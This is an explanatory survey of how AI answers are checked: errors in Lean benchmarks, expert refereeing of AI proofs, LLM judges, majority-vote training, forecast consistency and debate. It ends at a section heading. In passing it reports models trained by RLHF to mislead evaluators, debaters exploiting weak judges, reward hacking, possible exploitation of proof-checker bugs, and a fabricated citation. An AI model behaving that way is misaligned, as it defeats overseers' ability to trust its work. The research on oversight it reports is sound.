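In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements that its tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Once an audit exists, the second score takes almost no extra work, because it only requires recounting the existing verdicts without the faulty tasks.

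## Checking mathematical proofs

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. The method is unsound, because crossing out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. A checker that only compares final answers with a key would still mark the pupil's answer to 16/64 as correct.

Checking the final answer is even less useful when the task is to prove something. A request to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational already states the conclusion, so only the argument can be right or wrong. If the question is whether a conjecture is true, a random guess has an even chance of being right.

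*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI systems on research mathematics. In one problem, the systems had to prove or disprove that a certain random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly concluded that it does, but its proof used a published result as though it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. All three expert referees recommended rejection. A non-expert would have found the error hard to spot.

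Programmers test software on a sample of inputs, but every step of a proof has to be checked, because one false step can invalidate everything after it. Either a program checks the proof, which requires it to be written in a formal language, or someone who knows the field reads it.

### How Lean checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Much of the recent work on AI and mathematics uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving that software is correct. Here is a small theorem in Lean, which states that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

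```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces two claims, p and q, and gives the name h to a proof that both hold. The goal, `q ∧ p`, comes after the last colon. The symbol ∧ means "and".

The second line is the *proof term*, an expression that builds a proof of the goal from proofs already available. Since `h` proves both claims, `h.1` proves `p` and `h.2` proves `q`. The angle brackets combine them, in the new order, into a proof of `q ∧ p`.

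The *kernel*, a small program at the core of Lean, computes what the proof term proves and compares the result with the statement. Here they match, so the kernel accepts the proof. The term `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` would prove `p ∧ q` instead, so the kernel would reject it.

A person or a model usually writes a long proof as a series of commands called *tactics*, such as one that simplifies an expression, and Lean turns them into a proof term. A faulty tactic may produce a bad term, but the kernel still checks the term. Users therefore need to trust the kernel, but not the much larger software around it or whoever wrote the proof.

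Lean makes many more questions checkable, including most open problems in mathematics. As Epoch AI points out, these problems call for a proof of a general statement. Once someone has stated such a problem in Lean, the kernel can check any proposed proof of it.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel also accepts this theorem:

```lean
theorem surprise : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := rfl
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). They don't include −1, so Lean defines subtraction to give 0 whenever the usual result would be negative. The proof term `rfl` works when both sides compute to the same value, as they do here. If ℕ were replaced with ℤ, the integers, 2 − 3 would be −1 and the kernel would reject the proof. Lean also defines 2/0 as 0.

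Conventions like these can make a formal statement harder or easier to prove than the mathematician intended. "If x − y = 0, then x = y" is true for the integers, but it can't be proved for Lean's natural numbers because it is false there: 2 − 3 = 0. "For every number n there is a different number m with n − m = 0" is false for the integers but easy to prove for Lean's natural numbers by choosing m = n + 1.

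A theorem is also easy to prove if its conditions contradict each other, because it then makes no claim about any case that can occur. An early version of a problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, required a number N to be the smallest period of a sequence, but counted 0 among the smaller numbers to rule out. Every sequence repeats after 0 steps, so no N could meet the condition and any conclusion could be proved.

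In these cases, the kernel correctly verifies that the proof term proves the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

### How often formal statements are wrong

The problem with the impossible period comes from *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks. The audit used programs to scan 13 released versions of these benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total, for patterns such as a division with no condition ruling out zero. The scan produced 4,833 findings. This total is not an error rate, because many findings are only warnings and the same fault can appear several times when versions are copies of one another.

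For 398 of the findings, the programs proved mechanically that something was wrong, for example by finding numbers that make the statement false. ProverBench accounts for 208 of these, and almost all of those are apparently improper axioms. An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so if a problem's file declares the desired conclusion as an axiom, a model can "prove" it just by citing it.

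Faulty statements can raise or lower provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Other statements were weaker than the problems they were meant to express. Repairing such statements in ProofNet, another of the five benchmarks, lowered the provers' scores.

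A simple program can detect a division that isn't guarded against zero, but it can't determine whether a formal statement expresses the original problem. Language models can look for such mismatches, though they may raise many false alarms. On 92 labeled problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real.

Experts who translate statements by hand make mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems from a leading mathematics journal. After people had translated and reviewed all the statements, the team had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit them. The models found translation mistakes in 11. In seven others, the original journal paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team checked the models' findings by hand and fixed all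 the problems before releasing the dataset.

Larger collections need constant repair. By October 2026, the maintainers of FormalConjectures, which has 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 fixes for wrong translations.

A suspiciously easy proof sometimes reveals a mistake in the formal statement of a problem. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the formal version of one of Paul Erdős's problems. Nobody had noticed until then that this version was weaker than the one Erdős had intended.

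When translation is fully automatic, no person is there to notice mistakes in it. Gupta and Joshi cite JURY-RL, a method that translates a model's answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The rule-based answer checkers that Huang and colleagues tested had higher precision on ordinary mathematics problems. The two results come from different tests, but they show that adding a proof checker doesn't necessarily make the whole procedure more reliable. Lean's kernel very rarely makes mistakes, so most of the wrong acceptances probably came from the translation step.

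The software around the kernel can also report success when it shouldn't. Before version 4.20, a bug in Lean let a tactic called `apply?` appear to complete a proof that the kernel had not properly checked. At least three of the proofs credited to the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. The Lean community has released a tool called `comparator`, which accepts only a conservative set of axioms and forbids some risky tactics.

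### Reading proofs written in prose

Mathematicians still write most proofs in ordinary language and rely on colleagues to read them. First Proof, the test that included the random process, grades AI systems the same way. Its first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and the Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organisers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to vet.

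For the second batch, in June, the organisers recruited 30 expert referees. The ten problems came from mathematicians' own research, and each had a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. Four AI systems had 24 hours to solve them. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, and two or three referees graded each of the 39 solutions, mostly during a two-day meeting at Harvard.

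The referees rated each solution essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit for rejection. A solution passed if it received either of the top two ratings. An error called for only minor revisions if an expert could so obviously fix it that nobody would need to review the fix. A correct proof passed even if it was badly written and had poor citations.

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, many solutions covered the routine steps in great detail but passed over the hardest ones. In one case, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it was supposed to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem, but the paper contains no such result. A reader who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong with the rest of the argument.

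Language models can grade solutions much more cheaply, but they don't always grade the proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) used one language model to compare another system's results with the published answers. Such a comparison checks only the conclusion, not the reasoning, so it would have accepted ChatGPT's faulty proof about the random process, which reached the right conclusion.

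Having models review the arguments is more ambitious. The academic teams in First Proof built systems in which models check and improve each other's work. These systems also tried to check citations, but the referees still found many that were missing or incorrect. One system's solution to Problem 8 relied on a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

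### Six or seven out of ten

That solution came from ProofCouncil, which still did best of the four systems. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University developed most of it. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that ProofCouncil got "six or seven" of the ten problems right. Howlett said the count was uncertain because some answers had flaws that might or might not count as minor.

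According to the organisers' published decisions, ProofCouncil had exactly six passes. The organisers rejected its solutions to Problems 4 and 8 and decided that its solution to Problem 10 needed major revisions. It submitted nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the main model inside ProofCouncil, solved Problem 6 essentially flawlessly when it ran alone, and the organisers think ProofCouncil could plausibly have done the same. The uncertainty about a seventh pass may therefore come more from a technical failure than from doubtful grading.

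The referees sometimes disagreed, but usually not about whether a solution should pass. One considered ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 essentially flawless, while another asked for minor revisions. On Problem 8, they debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. The organisers' summaries describe no solution that one referee would have passed and another would have failed. This is encouraging evidence that experts can agree on whether a proof basically works, but the referees were in the same room and could ask each other mathematical questions, so their verdicts weren't entirely independent.

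The standard for solving Problem 3 was less clear. The problem asked for which probabilities a certain inequality holds, and the mathematicians who set it did not have a complete answer. They had proved the inequality for all probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed that result, but it proved the inequality for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of values that appears to be new. It also showed that the inequality fails everywhere else between 1/3 and 1. All three referees recommended minor revisions, so the answer counts as one of the six passes, though a stricter grader could have called it incomplete without finding any error in it.

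Proofs were much easier to get than the experts' time to check them. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that running the system cost about $350 per problem, and a single query to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro about $12. Howlett says that refereeing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more, and Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task".

The organisers took this burden into account in the third batch, in October 2026. They scored each solution from −1 to 1, so a system could lose points for a bad proof but scored zero if it submitted nothing. ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right and GPT-6 Astra got seven. Another system, Siege, declined to answer five problems and got three right. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the second and third batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed.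 ProofCouncil's rise from six correct solutions to nine may partly reflect these changes.

### Too many proofs to read

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten new results found by an internal version of its Astra model. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the company's prices for a related model. The internal model then translated every argument into Lean.

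Two months later, OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts at once. *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within 24 hours. A wrong sign in a geometry proof had invalidated one paper's main result, and the other two depended on it. Of the remaining 719 manuscripts, 300 (42%) had a Lean check by 7 October.

Three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence of how many of the papers contain errors, because nobody could have read tens of thousands of pages in a day. But they show how an error can spread when an AI system builds one paper on another. A kernel would normally reject a step with a wrong sign, but it would accept a correct proof of a statement that the translator had written with the wrong sign.

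### How mathematicians verified the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that the function is zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean code, about 17 million lines.

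No referee could have read that much, but within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), follows four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the proof came out:

- Is the formal statement right? It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
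- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same proof file.
- Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.
- Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

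Many benchmarks fail the first question. In this case, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the statement more than a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. People also only had to examine the statement and the definitions behind it, which are tiny compared with the 17 million lines that the checkers handled.

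Whether proof checkers themselves can be trusted became a more pressing question in 2026. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that people found a number of them in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Running several independently written checkers reduces the risk, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner had just written `con-leche`, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and the communities used it on Alpöge's proof.

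Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations they rely on.

Around the same time, a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo appeared, written in prose. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. AI can therefore also speed up the checking of prose proofs, at least when they contain a flaw. If those readers had found no problems, mathematicians still could not have been sure that the proof was correct.

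*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that peer review no longer decides whether a proof is correct for problems that can be stated formally. Its author had earlier submitted a proof, and a reviewer advised formalising it in Lean with the help of AI agents before sending it anywhere else. The attempt took months and exposed a gap in the proof.

Referees do more than look for errors, however, and the kernel's acceptance of a proof doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann hypothesis as proved before any of them understood the proof. Rubinstein has begun writing a guide to the proof with three AI models, and it had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality but doesn't yet prove that inequality in terms a reader could follow. It reduces the inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which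 it proves outright.

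## Judging an answer without a key

Most questions that people ask AI systems come with no answer key, test suite or formal statement. To check the answers, developers can have another model grade them, see whether several answers to the same question match, or ask people who are less skilled in the subject than the model. Researchers measure how often these methods fail by testing them on questions whose answer key is withheld.

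### A model that sees only the question and the answer

Without a key, a judge has to work out whether a response is true. This can be easier than answering the question, because the judge can substitute a proposed solution into an equation or reject a response that contradicts itself. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The models solved 60% to 74% of the tasks, but when judging such solutions they were right 76% to 91% of the time. A judge that accepted every solution would have been right about as often as the models solved the tasks, so the judges' higher accuracy came from catching errors.

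If there is no quicker way to check an answer, the judge may have to solve the problem itself and compare results. A judge that can solve 70% of the problems will accept about 70% of the correct answers and wrongly reject the rest. It will also reject any wrong answer, unless it makes the same mistake.

*Variation in Verification* tested judging on 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Fifteen models, most of them small or medium-sized open models, answered the questions and judged each other's answers. The judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict and were not given the answer key.

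The judges rejected more of the correct answers on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the study's false negative rate was 0.6% on the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% on the hardest. The share of wrong answers that the judges caught showed no clear trend with difficulty. One would expect both results if the judges solved the problems themselves, and the study's examples suggest that they often did.

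Better problem solvers were usually better judges, but not on the hardest questions. On hard mathematics problems, the judges' accuracy levelled off at about 65%, averaged over right and wrong answers, where guessing gives 50%.

How often a checking model caught errors depended most on the strength of the model that wrote the answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so harder problems can't explain the drop. The weak models' wrong solutions tended to contradict themselves. A strong model might overlook a case early on but reason consistently after that, so its solution looked sound.

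The judge's false positive rate f therefore rose from 32% to 83%. If it accepted 95% of the correct answers from both models, its J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12. A ten-point improvement in the stronger model's true accuracy would then raise its measured score by only about one point. The 68% and 17% come from one judge and two answering models, but nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subjects.

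Developers also use judges as filters, keeping only the answers that the judge accepts. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut the gap between a 9-billion-parameter model and a 27-billion-parameter one from 10.3 points to 2.5. Filtering helped strong models much less, raising the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B by about ten points at most.

### Counting votes

Another method is to ask a model the same question many times and take its most common answer. This is *majority voting*, and it needs no judge.

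Majority voting, which takes a model's most common answer as correct, works when wrong answers are spread out but fails when they cluster. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer in more than 10%. With enough attempts, the right answer is almost always the most common. If the model is still right 30% of the time but makes the same mistake in 40% of its attempts, the mistake is almost always the most common answer, and more attempts only make this more certain. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some errors in majority answers generally can't be found or corrected without outside supervision.

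Developers often hope that different models will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 items, each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label served as the key.

Individual judges were right on 64% to 72% of the items. If their errors had been independent apart from the effect of item difficulty, a majority vote would have been right on about 94%. The majority vote was right on 72.0%, and the best single judge on 71.8%.

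Kohli measured how much information the panel carried with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

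All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of these. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped, because the average correlation between models' errors was only 0.05 higher for models from the same developer than for models from different ones. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors slightly more correlated.

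Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But Kohli got a similar result, 2.0 effective votes, on a test where judges picked the better of two responses and the right choice was fixed in advance. The best single judge scored 95.5% on that test, and the panel scored 92.7%.

A panel can still help someone without a key, who has no sure way of knowing which judge is best. On the 1,000 items, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, and the panel's vote was 4.5 percentage points more accurate.

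Agreement is even less informative when the judges know little about the subject. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had model judges predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows users two versions of something to see which works better. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges agreed with each other at 0.74 to 0.88, but with the test results at only about 0.2. An exploratory analysis estimated that 16 votes were worth about as much as two.

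### Training on the majority answer

Developers can also use the majority answer as a makeshift key for training. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method in which a model answers each question 64 times and a program uses the most common answer as the key, giving the usual reward of 1 to answers that match it and 0 to the others. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained this way on the questions of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, without their answers, and its score on the same questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

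At the start of this training, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Suppose the right answer to a question is 25. Out of ten responses, one says 25, two say 30, and the other seven each give a different wrong number. The majority answer is 30, so the program wrongly rewards the two responses that say 30 and wrongly gives 0 to the one that says 25. The other seven correctly get 0, so seven of the ten rewards are right even though the majority answer is wrong.

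When the label is right, all the rewards are right. An overall figure of 92% therefore means that about 87% of the rewards on the mislabelled questions were right, since 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.87 ≈ 0.92.

The 92% makes the rewards look better than they were. The model was right only about 13% of the time, so a program that gave every response 0 would have been right about 87% of the time. On every mislabelled question, only wrong responses earned a reward, so J was negative there.

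The training could still raise the score, because it made the model give its majority answer more consistently. Always giving the original majority answers would score 37%, not far below the 40.2% the trained model reached. But consistency explains only part of the gain. On another set of competition problems, a smaller model ended up more than 20 points above its original majority vote, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to the labels improving as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi caution that Qwen2.5-Math may have already seen some of the test problems, which casts doubt on results that depend on that model.

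Longer training on more questions eventually makes the model worse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Let p be the share of responses that give the majority answer. If each update ran to its optimum, it would multiply the odds p/(1 − p) by a constant, e^(1/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for changing the model. If the constant is 2, a majority answer that starts at 40% of responses rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and then 91%. Real updates raise the share by less, but they too raise it whether or not the answer is right.

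As the responses converge, the wrong answers become less varied and the rewards become less accurate. Once nine of the ten responses give 30, at least nine of the ten rewards are wrong. If a model converged on its original majority answer to every question, the share of correct rewards would fall from 92% to 37%.

He and colleagues trained a small model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first it did as well as a model trained on the correct answers, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Even with the most stable training settings they tried, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also tried other rewards based on the model's own confidence, some of which failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, since every extra word lowers that probability, and rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition.

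In one run with a different model, the share of correct rewards fell almost to zero within 200 steps. The training must have damaged even the majority answers that were right at the start, because those would have stayed right if the model had only converged on its original majority answers.

Models trained on 512 or more problems collapsed within 600 steps, while those trained on 128 or fewer did not. Small sets seem to change the model too little to do general damage. This fits the success on the examination, which has only 30 questions a year. One model even improved on other tests after training on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong, so a rising score is weak evidence that the labels are right.

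A limited amount of outside checking can prevent much of the damage. JURY-RL, which translates answers into Lean, rewards the majority answer only if a prover can prove it. Gupta and Joshi report that it scored an average of 35.40 on nine tests, compared with 35.56 for training on the correct answers. In another study, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

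A checker can improve training even when most of the responses it passes are wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses cases where training rewards a popular wrong answer and so makes it more popular. Its method checks responses with a software tool and gives those that pass more weight in the vote. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the responses that passed were correct, but the method still beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons. Discarding the responses that failed, instead of giving them less weight, made the results worse.

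### Forecasts that contradict each other

A related method is to check whether a model's answers to different questions are consistent. It is easy to check whether two forecasts for 2036 are compatible, even though nobody can yet check whether either is correct. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2035, and the probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one.

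Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a law will pass next year and, when asked separately, a 40% chance that it won't. The two probabilities add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong. Someone who bet on both outcomes at those odds would pay $1.10 and get back $1, whether or not the law passed.

Correcting the contradiction improves the forecasts slightly, whether or not the law passes. A 40% chance that it won't pass implies a 60% chance that it will, so the two forecasts are equivalent to 70% and 60%, which average 65%. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the law passes and 0 if it doesn't. Using 65% for both forecasts reduces the total penalty from 0.25 to 0.245 if the law passes, and from 0.85 to 0.845 if it doesn't. The gain is tiny compared with the difference between a good forecast and a bad one.

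Consistent forecasts can be useless or badly wrong. A model that assigns 50% to every event and 50% to its negation always passes the negation test. A model also passes if it assigns 95% to an event that almost certainly won't happen and 5% to its negation.

A model can also pass by noticing that two questions are a pair and subtracting its first answer from 1. Asking the questions in separate conversations makes this harder. Rewarding a model for consistency alone gives it no reason to prefer an informed forecast to 50% for everything. (Researchers have also used this kind of consistency to train probes that read a model's internal activations.)

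### People who know less than the model

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people are likely to approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this method on question answering and programming tasks with a withheld answer key. The training made the models' answers more convincing to human evaluators, even when the answers were wrong, but no more accurate.

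The researchers also trained models with a perfect reward, given only when an answer matched the key or a program passed all its tests. This made the models more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the question-answering task, the reward did not encourage good explanations, so evaluators often said they were unsure. Evaluators can therefore miss real improvements as well as approve of false ones.

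Training on approval also makes the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and reviewers catch 90 of them. If training removes exactly those 90, the model makes only ten errors, but reviewers catch none of them. Bowkis and colleagues expect this effect in research done by AI systems, and add that such systems may make mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to looking for.

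### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed helping the judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, giving the debater with the true answer an advantage. Researchers usually compare this method, called *debate*, with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong.

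*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported an early success for debate, which helped weaker judges find the right answers when the debaters argued about a text the judges couldn't see. But Elasky and colleagues point out that this advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text, so part of the benefit came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate had weak or no effects when judges could see everything the debaters could.

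Elasky and colleagues tested this harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. One model proposed a solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, with hidden tests and solutions as the key.

The researchers scored the judges with a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models and had no measurable effect for the other two. One of the three gains halved when the judge was given a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, it cut the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 points and left its false negative rate about the same.

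In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. Neither was true in the two unsuccessful pairs. One judge in the unsuccessful pairs checked the solution in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% with a critic, whose claims it tended to summarise instead. Because there were only five pairs, and the two conditions were either both met or both unmet in each, the experiment can't show which matters more.

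All of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no difference. This supports Christiano's view that a hidden flaw is easier to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. But the successful judges scored within about three points of their critics, so they usually missed the errors their critics missed. The critics were also free to give their own assessments, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a critic trying to get a wrong answer accepted.

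Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known technologies, such as mirror life, which would be made of mirror-image molecules. Each claim came with a false alternative. The judges chose one, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The experiment also used several language models as judges:

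| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Could chance explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Unlikely |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Unlikely |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Unlikely |

People in the debate group improved by 16 points, from below the 50% that guessing would give to only slightly above it. Those who talked with a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, finishing about nine points behind the debate group. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so chance could explain a gap of that size, and the evidence that debate helps people is encouraging but weak.

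Most of the language models could already give the right answer, so for them the experiment mainly tested whether a debate would lead them to a wrong one. It provides less evidence about questions that the judge can't answer alone.

Combining several people's verdicts worked better than using one person's. After people read the debates, a group vote weighted by each member's confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Discussing the debate with other people brought no further improvement. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts in groups of three, a copy that was alone in being right changed its verdict 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a copy that was alone in being wrong. In groups of different models, a model that was alone in being wrong changed its verdict more often than one that was alone in being right.

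Whether the truth is easier to defend may depend on what the judge already believes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had language models argue for true and false claims in conversations with people. The false claims were as persuasive as the true ones when people were unsure, and less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. But people were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. Each conversation involved only one model, so no opponent rebutted the false claims, as one would in a debate.

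Researchers have also begun to use debate in training. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment which found that training with debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. In another 2026 experiment they cite, debate with a weaker model as judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

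## Training a model against a checker that makes mistakes

When a checker wrongly accepts an answer during training, the model becomes slightly more likely to give that answer again, whereas the same mistake on a test distorts one score. Even so, training with some checkers that often make mistakes works almost as well as training with a perfect one, while others that rarely make mistakes at first can ruin a model.

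### One training step

Suppose a model writes ten responses to a question, and three are correct. A perfect checker gives each correct response a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.3. A response's *advantage* is its reward minus this average, which is 0.7 for a correct response and -0.3 for a wrong one. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

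Now suppose the checker makes *random errors*, so that its false positive rate f and false negative rate n are the same whatever the response contains. On average, a correct response earns 1 − n and a wrong one earns f. If a share p of the responses is correct, the group's average reward is f + Jp, which is also the formula for a measured score. Subtracting it gives the average advantages:

correct response: (1 − n) − (f + Jp) = J(1 − p)

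wrong response: f − (f + Jp) = −Jp

Random errors therefore multiply both advantages by J. With three correct responses out of ten:

| J | Correct response | Wrong response | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.70 | −0.30 | The model improves at full speed |
| 0.5 | +0.35 | −0.15 | It improves at about half the speed |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | It drifts at random |
| −0.5 | −0.35 | +0.15 | It gets worse |

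Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out that over many training steps, a model stops giving wrong responses if J is above zero and stops giving correct ones if J is below zero. So when J is above zero, random errors change how fast the model learns but not the final result. They tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python problems with errors added to the rewards. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

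Real training stops long before the model stops giving wrong responses, so slower learning usually means a lower final score. Gupta and Joshi report that the model in this experiment scored 20.8 when trained with correct rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

The difference between those last two scores may come from how GRPO, the most common algorithm of this kind, scales advantages. It divides each advantage by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong responses becomes J/σ. With J = 0.5 and 30% of the responses correct, the gap is 1.40 if all the errors are false negatives and 1.05 if they are all false positives. With 90% correct, it is 1.0 for false negatives and 2.3 for false positives. False positives should therefore slow learning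 more than false negatives while the model is weak, but less once it is strong.

Developers also often penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. The model then settles at an accuracy that depends on J, and longer training alone may not close the gap left by the checker's errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, which used a penalty and a fixed training budget, random checker errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

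### Random errors

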